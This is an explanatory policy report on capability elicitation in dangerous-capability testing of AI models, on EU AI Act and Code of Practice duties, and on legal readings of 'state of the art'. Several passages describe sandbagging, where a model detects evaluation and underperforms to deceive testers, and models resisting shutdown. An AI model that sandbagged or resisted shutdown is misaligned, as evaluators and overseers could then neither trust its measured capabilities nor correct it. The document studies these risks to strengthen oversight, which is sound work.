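# Standards for Adequate Capability Elicitation: What Rules Require of AI Developers and How Outsiders Judge Their Practice

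## What is capability elicitation, and why do rules ask for it?

Capability elicitation is the work of bringing out what a trained AI model can do, so that tests don't underestimate its abilities. Testers reword their instructions, give the model software tools, allow it more time or more attempts, or train it a little further. This matters most when a developer wants to know whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Such abilities emerge from training on huge amounts of data rather than being programmed in, so the developer learns what the model can do by testing it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early paper arguing for such tests, lists as one of their limits that models sometimes have capabilities nobody in the research community has noticed.

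According to *Singapore Consensus*, a joint statement of research priorities (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), existing regulations and company commitments require developers to assess risks, and release decisions depend on those assessments. The usual method is to set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a law or company policy requires stronger safeguards. A developer that reports that its model is below the threshold is making a rule-out claim. That claim may be false if the developer's tests drew out less capability than users or attackers could, a problem called under-elicitation.

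### How a dangerous capability evaluation works

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the procedure in four steps. Testers identify the ways a model could cause harm. They design proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the harmful ones. Then they try to get the model to do these tasks. If it can, some action follows, such as delaying release until the developer has dealt with the risk.

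In cybersecurity the proxy is often a "capture the flag" exercise, in which testers hide a string of characters in a target computer and the model has to break in and find it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses many of these exercises, along with question sets, probing by experts, and studies that compare people working with a model to people who have only internet search (*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*). Larger exercises chain many steps together, such as the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*.

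A model's score on any such test depends on the tester's choice of model version, wording of the instructions, tools, number of attempts, and inference budget (the computation, time or tokens the model may use, where tokens are the fragments of words it reads and writes). In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws called buffer overflows. Researchers on another project then built better software around the same model, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) cite this case in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI testing, concludes more generally that a capability claim without an account of the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

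### The means of elicitation

Prompting is the elicitation method that takes the fewest resources. A tester asks the model to reason step by step, or shows it a few solved examples first. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) collects such results. In one, step-by-step prompting improved a Google model's performance on a set of mathematical word problems more than increasing its size from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

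Tools let a model do more than write text. A small model trained to use a calculator and a search engine beat GPT-3 on tests of arithmetic and factual knowledge, even though GPT-3 took about twenty times as much computation to train. In a hacking test, a model without a command line can describe an attack but can't carry it out.

A scaffold is software around the model that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps. For example, it might have the model list subtasks, carry out the first, save the result and go on to the next. The software in the buffer overflow case was a scaffold. A strong model can now build a scaffold for a weaker one. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), all 72 such runs beat the weaker model's unaided score on puzzles about what other people believe, though the room for improvement shrank as the model being helped got stronger.

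Testers can also let the model attempt a task several times, either by starting over or by correcting its answer within the same run. They can raise the inference budget so that a long task is not cut short by a token limit.

An ordinary commercial model may also refuse to write an attack program. The refusal counts as a failure on the test, but an attacker who gets around it gets the program. Testers therefore want a helpful-only version, which hasn't been trained to refuse, or else they bypass the safeguards themselves.

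Finally, fine-tuning is further training on examples from the field being tested, such as several thousand virology questions with good answers. Davidson and colleagues estimate that it typically takes less than 1% of the computation used for the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Many people who could never train such a model from scratch could therefore fine-tune one, provided they have access to its weights or a fine-tuning service.

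Testers can also overestimate a model's capabilities, which happens when they tune prompts or training on the same tasks they later use in the test. AISI therefore keeps the tuning tasks separate from the test tasks.

### The rule-out argument

A high score on a sound test shows that the model can do the tested task, though not necessarily its real-world equivalent. A low score has at least two possible explanations. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to bring it out.

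Most early arguments for the safety of advanced models were expected to take the form "it is not capable enough to be dangerous", as *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote such an argument out in full for cyberattack. Stripped down, it runs like this:

1. If the model caused serious harm, it would be by one of the routes the developer has studied.
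2. A model able to help along those routes would score above a set mark on the proxy tasks, provided that the testers brought out its relevant abilities.
3. The testers did bring them out.
4. The model scored below the mark.
5. So the model cannot give dangerous help.

The third premise depends on elicitation. Without it, the fourth premise proves nothing about the model, however carefully the testers ran and graded the tasks. Goemans and colleagues therefore separate the claim of "no under-elicitation" from the claim that the evaluation was free of errors. They say the first claim can fail either because the testers did not try hard enough or because the model performed below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. The first two premises have problems that better elicitation can't fix. For instance, a model might find a route to harm that doesn't require the skill tested by the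 proxy task.

Barnett and Thiergart see no principled way to tell whether testers have got the best out of a model, and conclude that evaluations can set a lower bound on its capabilities but never an upper one. This seems right for the model's absolute ceiling. But to support a claim that rules out misuse, testers only have to get more out of the model than attackers would. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle if testers have helpful-only versions and fine-tuning while the public has only monitored access, though they doubted that the evaluations of 2024 met the condition. Testers lose this advantage once someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them. The advantage is also smaller against a state, which may own private collections of software flaws to train on. If the concern is a model acting on its own, there is no human attacker to outdo,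 so testers would have to come close to the model's true limit.

Another difficulty is that techniques improve after the test. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites Anthropic's informal estimate that such improvements were worth a threefold gain in efficiency each year. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend a safety buffer, meaning that safeguards start at a level of ability below the dangerous one. Their example is Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time.

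### What ten attempts are worth

A 10% chance of success per attempt becomes much higher for someone who can try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.1, that chance is about 65% after 10 attempts and about 95% after 29. Testers report the corresponding measure as pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

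The same arithmetic shows that a few failures prove little. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Repeated attempts are often not independent. If a model averages 10% across a set of tasks because it always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, ten attempts still yield 10%. Ten fresh attempts at that average can yield at most 65%, and only if the model has the same chance of solving every task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions. The models solved 42% of the questions in one long run and 61% at least once in ten runs that shared the same total budget. Ten independent attempts would have solved 97% even with a success rate of only 30% on every question,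 which is roughly what the models managed at the much smaller budget usual for that exam.

Splitting a budget across several runs can also lower performance. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run.

Pass@k also assumes that someone can pick out the successful attempt. A hacker usually can, by checking whether the attack program opens the target machine. A novice with ten different laboratory protocols, nine of them wrong, can't tell which to trust without expensive lab work. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much this knowledge helps by letting models resubmit answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25 percentage points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and 9 when they were not. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such feedback is realistic where an external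 check exists, as with running code, and less so for open-ended expert reasoning. So pass@10 is a fair guide to the risk from a patient hacker but probably overstates the risk from a biology novice. The size of the overstatement depends on whether the novice has some other way to choose, such as a second model that ranks the answers.

### How large is the effect?

AISI's guide to its own practice, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, describes the gains from elicitation as comparable to increasing training compute "between five and twenty times". The figure matches the survey by Davidson and colleagues, who invented a common unit for such gains, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with an amount of computation *C* reaches a certain score after a technique is applied, and a model without the technique would need an estimated *C′* to reach the same score, the gain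 is *C′*/*C*.

The survey supports the figure only loosely. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments; they worked from published results on models from roughly 2020 to 2023, and in many cases could calculate only a minimum. Most techniques came out above 5 and many above 20, so 20 is not an upper limit. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a summary by one of the organisations involved, gives 5 to 20 in its heading and 5 to 30 in its results. Single estimates range from no gain (a translation tool that did not improve translation) to more than 2,000 on two mathematics benchmarks. There are reasons to discount the high estimates. Researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their technique does best, and Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains when they rechecked step-by-step prompting on more recent models. The unit also doesn't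 work for many agent scaffolds, because no model of any size can do those tasks without the scaffold.

Later work adds to the doubts about a single multiplier. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) shows that the multiplier for improvements in training methods can depend on the scale at which it is measured. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* found a gain of about tenfold on three science and mathematics tests when models learned to reason at length before answering. However, developers now train their models to do this, so it is no longer something for a tester to add.

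The most useful recent evidence comes from studies that vary the budget directly and don't use the unit. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the cyber tasks that the best models could complete four times out of five from about 2 hours of skilled human work to about 14. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the usual budget tenfold, they saw a gain of 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, with wide variation between models, and almost no gain on a set of medical conversations. Newer models tended to gain more from a larger budget and less from parallel attempts. Five to twenty times is therefore a reasonable rough estimate of what one good technique did for an older model on a suitable benchmark, but nobody can use it to correct a particular low score.

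### Why a developer might stop early

Thorough elicitation costs money, though less than one might expect. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, reports an average cost of about $10 for a run of up to 50 million tokens. At that price, five runs on each of 71 tasks cost about $3,550. Costs then rise steeply, because each doubling of the budget raises the success rate by only about the same amount. Staff and time are probably a bigger burden. AISI estimates that a standard round of testing with some manual elicitation takes one to two weeks, and the deepest kind takes several weeks, just before a release, when a company has the least time to spare.

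Finding a dangerous capability can burden a developer more than the testing itself, because the developer may then have to build new safeguards, restrict the model or delay it. If the testers miss the capability, the release goes ahead. Goemans and colleagues raise a similar worry that commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on. These pressures can affect even developers acting in good faith. If a model scores poorly at programming, its developer has a strong reason to find out what went wrong with the test, since customers will compare the score with a rival's. The developer has little commercial reason to look further into a poor score at planning a cyberattack, because that result is good news.

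A rule that required only test results would therefore favour developers that put the least effort into elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart would require developers to state and justify their assumptions, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate, and have outside experts review the justification. The European Union has gone some way towards this by including elicitation in what it expects from providers of the most capable models.

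## What does EU law require of elicitation?

The EU's rule on testing takes up a few lines of the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. Article 55(1)(a), as given in RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires certain providers (companies that place a model on the EU market) to evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to bring out harmful behaviour.

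The article doesn't mention elicitation. A company could read it as requiring only one run of a well-known benchmark on the model as released. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, makes that reading hard to defend. Its rules on elicitation are in the chapter on safety and security.

### Which models the rule covers

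Article 55 applies to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. These are roughly the most capable models on the market, whose misuse or failure could do serious harm across the EU. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a law firm's summary, says a model enters this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

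The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wrote it expecting it to cover about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement published with the full text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years. This matters for elicitation because meeting their standard takes specialist staff and a large computing budget.

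New models have had to comply since 2 August 2025, and models released before then have until 2 August 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers, sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about Article 55.

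### Signing the Code, or not

The Code is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that it is an adequate tool for showing compliance (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). A signatory can therefore show that it tested to the state of the art by demonstrating that it followed the safety chapter.

A provider outside the Code has less certainty about how to comply. Unless it complies with a European harmonised standard, *Article 55* requires it to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission decides whether those means are adequate. The provider may use methods that the Code does not mention, but the Code also informs how the Commission assesses such alternatives, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*. A company that refuses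 to sign should therefore still expect the AI Office to compare its elicitation with the Code's standard.

Some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code (Kroet, 2025). In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. An earlier version of the list had 28 names, but the eight that later disappeared were not leading model developers. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so the elicitation rules apply to it in full. Meta declined to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025), and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list either.

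### What Appendix 3.2 asks for

The central provision, Appendix 3.2, requires signatories to conduct their evaluations with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". The Code's glossary defines model elicitation as technical work to "systematically enhance" a model's capabilities so that testers can accurately measure the full range that "can likely be attained".

Under the Code's definition, elicitation includes enhancing the model, so a provider that only measures the model as it comes has not done any. The provider has to measure what someone could get out of the model, which may be much more than it shows by default. Because the definition includes the word "likely", the provider doesn't have to find the most the model could possibly do.

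The definition also extends beyond capabilities to propensities (what a model tends to do, such as deceiving people), affordances (what its setup lets it do, such as running programs) and effects.

The glossary also defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond "best practice", the methods that providers of such models already accept as best. A provider therefore can't defend weak elicitation by pointing out that its competitors do the same, though it is harder to say how a court would read the phrase.

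A provider must use techniques that minimise two risks, one of which is under-elicitation. The Code's examples include adjusting test-time compute (the inference budget), rate limits, scaffolding and tools, as well as fine-tuning and prompt engineering. These are only examples, so a provider may skip fine-tuning. It would need a reason, though, because Measure 10.1 requires signatories to record their key decisions in assessing risk and give the AI Office that record on request.

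The other risk is that the model deceives its testers, and the Code gives sandbagging as an example. The glossary's account of deception includes a model detecting that it is being evaluated and underperforming. Extra attempts do little against a model that holds back on every one, so this part of the duty calls for other methods. The glossary's passage on valid experiments suggests some, such as reading transcripts in detail and using techniques that measure or reduce a model's ability to evade oversight. If the developer itself had trained the model to score low, "model deception" would be an odd description, but the duty to minimise under-elicitation would still apply.

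One of the Code's recitals (introductory statements that guide interpretation) says providers may use methods short of the state of the art if those methods can "conclusively" rule out a systemic risk. This exception is sensible for a model that is nowhere near dangerous, but it is slightly circular, because a low score on a simple test is conclusive only if better elicitation would not have raised it much. The exception is safest where a model stays far below the threshold even when given some tools and repeated attempts.

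### Two minimum tests

Appendix 3.2 then sets two minimum requirements, and a signatory has to meet both.

First, the elicitation must match the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors relevant to the risk scenario. If the scenario is a criminal gang using the model to break into hospitals, the testers have to be at least as good as the gang at getting the model to perform.

The provider writes these scenarios itself. Measure 2.2 requires only that they be "appropriate", including in their number and detail, so the provider can to some extent choose which adversary to consider. The elicitation rules do not define a minimum adversary, but the Code's rules on protecting models from theft do. The glossary describes that minimum outside attacker as about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and existing infrastructure for cyberattacks.

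A provider would still find it difficult to justify a set of scenarios that involved only amateurs. Every signatory has to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For both weapons and cyberattacks, the Code's description includes lowering the barriers for malicious actors and increasing the impact they can achieve. Increasing impact mostly concerns people who are already skilled.

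Loss of control may not involve a misuse actor. If the worry is that a model will resist being shut down, there is no actor for the provider to match under the first minimum, and the provider falls back on the general duty to use state-of-the-art elicitation. This is unfortunate because loss of control is also the risk for which testers need to get closest to the model's true limit.

The second minimum is to match the expected use context, for example with equivalent scaffolding or tool access. To determine that context, the provider has to consider any planned or considered integration of the model into an AI system. It also has to consider known current integrations of similar models, if it can't rule out a similar use of its own model.

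### A bare model and a coding agent

Suppose that a company is about to release a model that is good at programming. To check for dangerous cyber capabilities it uses 100 capture-the-flag tasks, and its policy requires stronger safeguards once a model solves 50. The testers give the model each task once, as text, without a command line. It solves 8. The company's customers, meanwhile, run its previous model inside a coding agent, which is a scaffold that opens files, executes commands, reads the error messages and tries again. They will switch to the new model on release day. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

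The test doesn't match the expected use context. If the company sells the coding agent, the agent is a planned integration. If customers or other software firms built it, it is a known use of a similar model, and a company that sells programmers access to its models can hardly rule out the same use of the next one. The testers don't have to try every customer's product, but they need an equivalent scaffold with equivalent tools. They build one, and the model now solves 31 tasks.

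The company might have avoided this result if it had offered the model only in a chat window with no tools and no programming interface. It would then have had some basis for excluding similar use, at least until it changed the product.

For misuse actors, the company's scenario involves a criminal group with ordinary paid accounts. The group can run the same coding agent, try as often as it likes and tell which attempt worked, so the testers allow ten attempts per task. They also switch to a helpful-only version of the model because they assume the group can get around refusals. The model solves 56 tasks at least once.

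| Test setup | Tasks solved out of 100 | Matches use context? | Matches the criminal group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model, one attempt | 8 | No | No |
| Coding agent, one attempt | 31 | Yes | No |
| Coding agent, ten attempts, no refusals | 56 | Yes | Yes |

Only the last result reaches the company's threshold of 50. A provider that had fixed the missing tools and stopped there would have reported 31 and gone ahead with the release. Since both tests are minimums, even the last setup might not be enough. If a published technique would reliably add another ten tasks, the provider would probably have to try it or explain why it didn't, whether or not the criminal group had heard of it.

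The original score of 8 is a reasonable baseline for showing how much the tools added, but it can't support the claim that the model is below the threshold.

### Time, access and engineers

Evaluation teams are unlikely to elicit a model's capabilities well if the model is heavily safeguarded or they have only a few days, so Appendix 3.4 sets out what they need. They should have access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". Because of the words "if it exists", a company that never made a helpful-only version does not clearly have to make one. Where appropriate, teams should also get access to the model's internal calculations and its chains of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

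The Code requires computing budgets large enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. It also requires enough engineering support to inspect the results and fix software bugs or refusals that artificially lower the score. The engineering requirement may be the Code's most practical one on elicitation, because a crashed test program or a refusal is usually recorded as a failed task, and only a person who reads the transcript can distinguish it from a real failure.

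The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate evaluation period for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. This is longer than AISI allows for a standard round of testing. It is fairly generous for a team that has its tests ready but tight for one that doesn't, because the period also has to cover designing or adapting the tests, debugging them and analysing the results. Since the figure is an example, a provider could argue for less.

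External evaluators are entitled to the same kind of access, information and time. Signatories must use them unless the model counts as similarly safe (explained below) or an early search finds nobody qualified. It is unsettled how much access external evaluators should have when they work within a provider for an extended period. The AI Office was still asking experts about this in the European Commission's *Call for participants*, dated 27 November 2026.

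### A margin for what the testers missed

Measure 4.1 of the Code requires signatories to define risk tiers in terms of measurable model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin. The margin has to account for uncertainties that include improvements in capability after the assessment, later circumvention of safeguards, and under-elicitation, which happens even when testers are careful.

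The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't specify its size, which can decide whether a model is under the limit. In the example above, a model whose provider stopped at 31 solved tasks would be under the effective limit of 40 if the margin were ten tasks, but over the limit of 30 if the margin were 20. The provider can propose the figure, but it has to state it, because Measure 7.2 requires details of the margins when the provider justifies the release to the AI Office.

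A wide margin also doesn't excuse poor elicitation. Appendix 3.2 applies however wide the margin is, and a provider that hasn't tried tools or repeated attempts has little idea how wide its margin would need to be.

The Code addresses improvements that come after release by requiring providers to update their reports. Under Measure 7.6, a provider must do so if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer holds. The listed examples include changes that give the model access to more tools or more computation at the time of use, and material improvements in evaluation methods. A new scaffold that doubled the model's score on cyber tasks would plausibly qualify. Providers must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when nothing about the model has changed.

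### What the AI Office gets to see

Before placing a model on the market, a signatory prepares a confidential Model Report for the AI Office, which receives it without redactions unless national security laws require them. Under Measure 7.3, the report must include all evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks and describe how the signatory ran and scored the tests and how it elicited the model. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk with the model "fully elicited", and describe the access and resources the signatory's own testing teams had.

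The provider also includes at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office may ask for more. With the bare model in the example, even a few samples might show the model writing sensible commands that it had no means of running. It is much less clear whether five are enough to reveal subtler problems.

A weakness in the timing is that a model could be in public use for three weeks before the AI Office learns how the provider elicited its capabilities. If the AI Office considers a provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version has to cover the reasons for going ahead with the release and any material changes to the risk landscape, but not the material listed in Measure 7.3.

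### Where the duty is weaker

The full standard applies to the full risk assessment, which a provider carries out at least before placing a model on the market. During development, Measure 1.2 calls for "lighter-touch" evaluations at set points. These don't have to meet Appendix 3, so the bare, single-attempt test would be acceptable. This saves effort, and the final assessment should catch what the quick checks miss. But the quick checks also help the provider decide when to test more closely. If they underestimate a half-trained model's capabilities, the provider may work with it internally for months before testing it properly.

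A second reduction applies to "similarly safe or safer" models. Under Appendix 2.2, a provider can claim this status for one risk at a time by comparing its model with a "safe reference model". In summary, the provider must foresee no materially different risk scenario, the new model must score no higher on light benchmarks of general and risk-specific ability, and there must be no other known reason to think the risk has increased. The provider may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk. If the model qualifies, the provider can skip external evaluation for that risk and doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access after release.

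Here, too, the result depends on elicitation. If testers get less out of the new model than out of the old one, the new model will look no more capable. The Code partly guards against this by requiring providers to run the benchmarks under Measure 3.2, which refers to Appendix 3, and to leave a wide enough margin for measurement error. But the reference model may have had little scrutiny, because any model that was on the market before the Code came out can serve as one if the provider knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

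The public sees the least, because Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would undermine their safeguards. A summary must include high-level descriptions of the results and the safeguards, but the measure doesn't mention elicitation. A provider could therefore publish the score of 8 out of 100 and leave out that the model had no command line.

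Some critics think the rules leave providers too much freedom even in what they tell the regulator. GovAI, a research organisation, finds that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risks, which makes results hard to compare between companies. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that deciding when to stop testing is itself a safety decision, and that nobody compels providers to disclose it as one. This is slightly overstated for signatories, who must record their key decisions and hand them over on request. But no provision requires a provider to state why it stopped eliciting when it did, which may be the most informative thing it could report.

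### How the wording changed

The Code went through three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Published first draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the first as requiring "best-in-class evaluation practices". The second draft attached measurable targets to many commitments, and the one for elicitation involved the number of engineering hours spent.

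The third draft, which the Commission presented on 11 March 2025, dropped that target (CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). According to the drafters' notes in Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), counting hours seemed inappropriate for the size and structure of many providers and "would not be sufficient either". The drafters were probably right, since a company can log a thousand hours on prompts that make no difference, while one engineer who notices a broken tool may double the score in an afternoon. Still, a regulator could easily have checked a count of hours, and no equally simple measure of effort replaced it.

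The text changed again before July:

| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What testers should find | The "upper limit" of current and reasonably foreseeable capabilities | The full range that "can likely be attained" |
| Level of effort | State of the art, in proportion to the risk | At least state of the art, with proportionality left to a general recital |
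| Misuse actors | One of four aims, with a remark that some actors can't fully elicit a model | One of two minimum requirements |
| Use context | Separate measures on reasonably foreseeable integrations | The other minimum requirement, limited to planned, considered or known integrations |
| Safety margin | "Sufficiently wide", and in numbers where possible | "Appropriate", with no preference for numbers |

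The final version drops the "upper limit", which no tester could have shown they had reached. This makes it more modest and easier to apply. An official can check whether a test used the same kind of scaffold as customers do, but a dispute about a model's foreseeable upper limit could go on indefinitely. The change to the safety margin is harder to defend, because an outsider can question a margin given in numbers.

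The rules on similar models also became looser. Under the third draft, a provider could rely on an earlier assessment only for a model derived directly from one that had gone through the Code's process. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, welcomed this in its comments, *EU AI Act*, as a way to avoid duplicated work. The drafters warned that defining similar models too broadly could open "a big loop-hole" and asked for criticism. The final text dropped the requirement of direct derivation and allowed older models as references, but it added a comparison on risk-specific benchmarks.

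The drafters received 354 survey responses on the first draft and 336 on the second, but their notes attribute the requests for these changes only to "stakeholders". *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called parts of the third draft overly complex, inflexible and beyond what the Act requires, and asked for further simplification. The shorter final text is consistent with that request, but this doesn't show that industry rewrote the elicitation clause. The drafters had their own reasons for dropping the hours target, and the two minimum tests gave providers a more definite obligation than the March draft had.

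## What do "state of the art" and "best efforts" mean as legal duties?

After the drafters of the Code dropped the count of engineering hours, the EU's elicitation rule depended mostly on the phrase "state of the art". Judges have interpreted that phrase and similar ones in disputes over nuclear reactors and defective products, and "best efforts" in disputes over railways, beer and copyright. None of these cases concerns AI, but they give some idea of how a court would approach an elicitation dispute.

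### The Code's own definitions

The safety chapter's glossary, reprinted in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines "state of the art" as the forefront of the field and ranks it above "best practice", which is whatever providers already accept as best. Because so few providers are covered, a handful of companies would set best practice through their own conduct. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for the purpose, and a provider can meet that standard with best practice, the state of the art or something newer than both.

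The Code asks for "appropriate" safety mitigations and risk scenarios, so a provider can sometimes defend these by showing that it did what other providers do, but it can't defend its elicitation that way.

A provider with a weak model will want to rely on Recital (a), the exception for risks that a less advanced method can conclusively rule out. But the exception concerns "appropriate" measures, while Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art elicitation without that condition. EU courts use a law's recitals to interpret its provisions, not to override them, and would probably treat the Code's recitals the same way. The provider could fairly reply that, under Recital (i), readers should interpret every measure by its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. Weeks of elicitation on a model that can hardly write a working program would do little for that purpose.

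Measure 10.1 requires a provider to keep a justification for the methods it chose and give it to the AI Office on request. The wording covers only those methods, but this limit may matter little in practice, because a provider can hardly justify a scaffold as state of the art without comparing it to the alternatives.

Measure 3.5, on monitoring models after release, requires signatories to use "best efforts" to gather information for forecasting when they will have a model above the highest risk tier that any of their models has reached. The rest of that monitoring must be "appropriate". The drafters used "best efforts" for a forecast, which nobody can promise to get right. For elicitation, they wrote that signatories "will ensure" a state-of-the-art level, so a provider that tries hard but falls short of that level has not complied.

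### Trying and achieving

Lawyers in France and other civil-law countries distinguish obligations of means from obligations of result. A doctor has an obligation of means and must treat the patient with care, but doesn't have to cure them. A carrier has an obligation of result and is in breach if the parcel doesn't arrive, however careful the driver was. A patient who sues must therefore prove that the doctor was careless, while a customer only has to prove that the parcel never arrived. The carrier can then avoid liability only by showing that something like an unforeseeable disaster prevented delivery.

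A duty of best efforts is an obligation of means. The UNIDROIT Principles, a widely used set of model rules for international contracts, define it as a duty to make the efforts that a reasonable person of the same kind would make in the same circumstances.

The Code's elicitation duty works partly like an obligation of result, because the provider must use methods of a certain level. A provider that used weak methods has broken the duty, even if later tests show the model to be harmless. But providers don't have to find everything a model can do, and the required safety margin allows for capabilities that testers miss. A provider that used the best known methods and still missed a capability has therefore met the duty. However, the provider's techniques must also "minimise" the risk of under-elicitation. Nobody can reduce that risk to zero, so a court would have to ask how much more the provider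 could have done, which is much closer to the question courts ask about doctors.

### How high is the state of the art?

The most influential answer comes from the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). A farmer who lived within a mile of a planned fast breeder reactor at Kalkar had sued to have its licence revoked. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution in light of existing scientific knowledge and technology, and the courts had to decide whether such an open-ended law was precise enough. The Constitutional Court upheld the law and described three ways a legislature can tie a rule to technical progress.

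A law can refer to generally recognised technical rules. Officials and judges then only have to find out what most practising technicians think, but the law lags behind new technology. A law can instead refer to the state of the art, which doesn't depend on general recognition or practical confirmation. This avoids the lag but makes it harder for a court to establish the facts. A third option, existing scientific knowledge, is stricter still. The judges accepted some legal uncertainty for the sake of safety, since fixed technical rules would soon be out of date.

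The lowest of these standards closely resembles the Code's "best practice". Schmitz argues in *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of 'State of the Art'* that the German scale also works for EU law, and that a technique usually reaches the state of the art when it enters the market. Until then it belongs to the highest standard, which covers the latest scientific knowledge even if nobody can yet put it into practice. The Code's "state of the art" seems slightly higher than the German one because its definition includes the forefront of research. A scaffold described in a research paper but not yet built into any product could therefore count as state of the art under the Code.

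A provider could object that the Code is meant to implement Article 55, which refers to "standardised" protocols and tools. A standardised protocol is rarely at the forefront of research. The argument is serious, especially for a provider that hasn't signed the Code and so hasn't accepted its glossary. But Article 8 of the AI Act, on high-risk AI systems, refers to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art. Article 55 lacks those words, which suggests that it doesn't require general acceptance.

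Schmitz also describes the state of the art as an objective test that doesn't depend on what a particular company can afford. Cost matters only where a law separately includes it. For example, Articles 25 and 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) require an organisation handling personal data to take into account the state of the art, the cost of implementation, the kind of processing and the risk. Appendix 3.2 makes the state of the art a minimum rather than one consideration among several, and it doesn't mention cost. A small developer could appeal to the Code's recitals on proportionality and on simpler compliance for small companies, but their clearest concession concerns reporting.

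In data protection law, the duty also changes as technology advances. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2019) apply the duty even to systems older than the GDPR. In the consultation version, the Board interprets "state of the art" as a duty to keep up with technological progress. A company can therefore fall out of compliance without changing anything, as Mondaq's *New European Data Protection Board Guidance On Data Protection By Design* points out.

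### Does it help that nobody else did it?

Judges in Europe and America have refused to let an industry set its own standard. In the European case, a 1985 directive makes producers pay for damage caused by defective products even if they weren't at fault, unless they can prove that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This exception is called the development-risk defence. British law based it on what a producer of similar products "might be expected" to discover. The Commission sued, arguing that this wording excused companies that had taken their industry's usual precautions.

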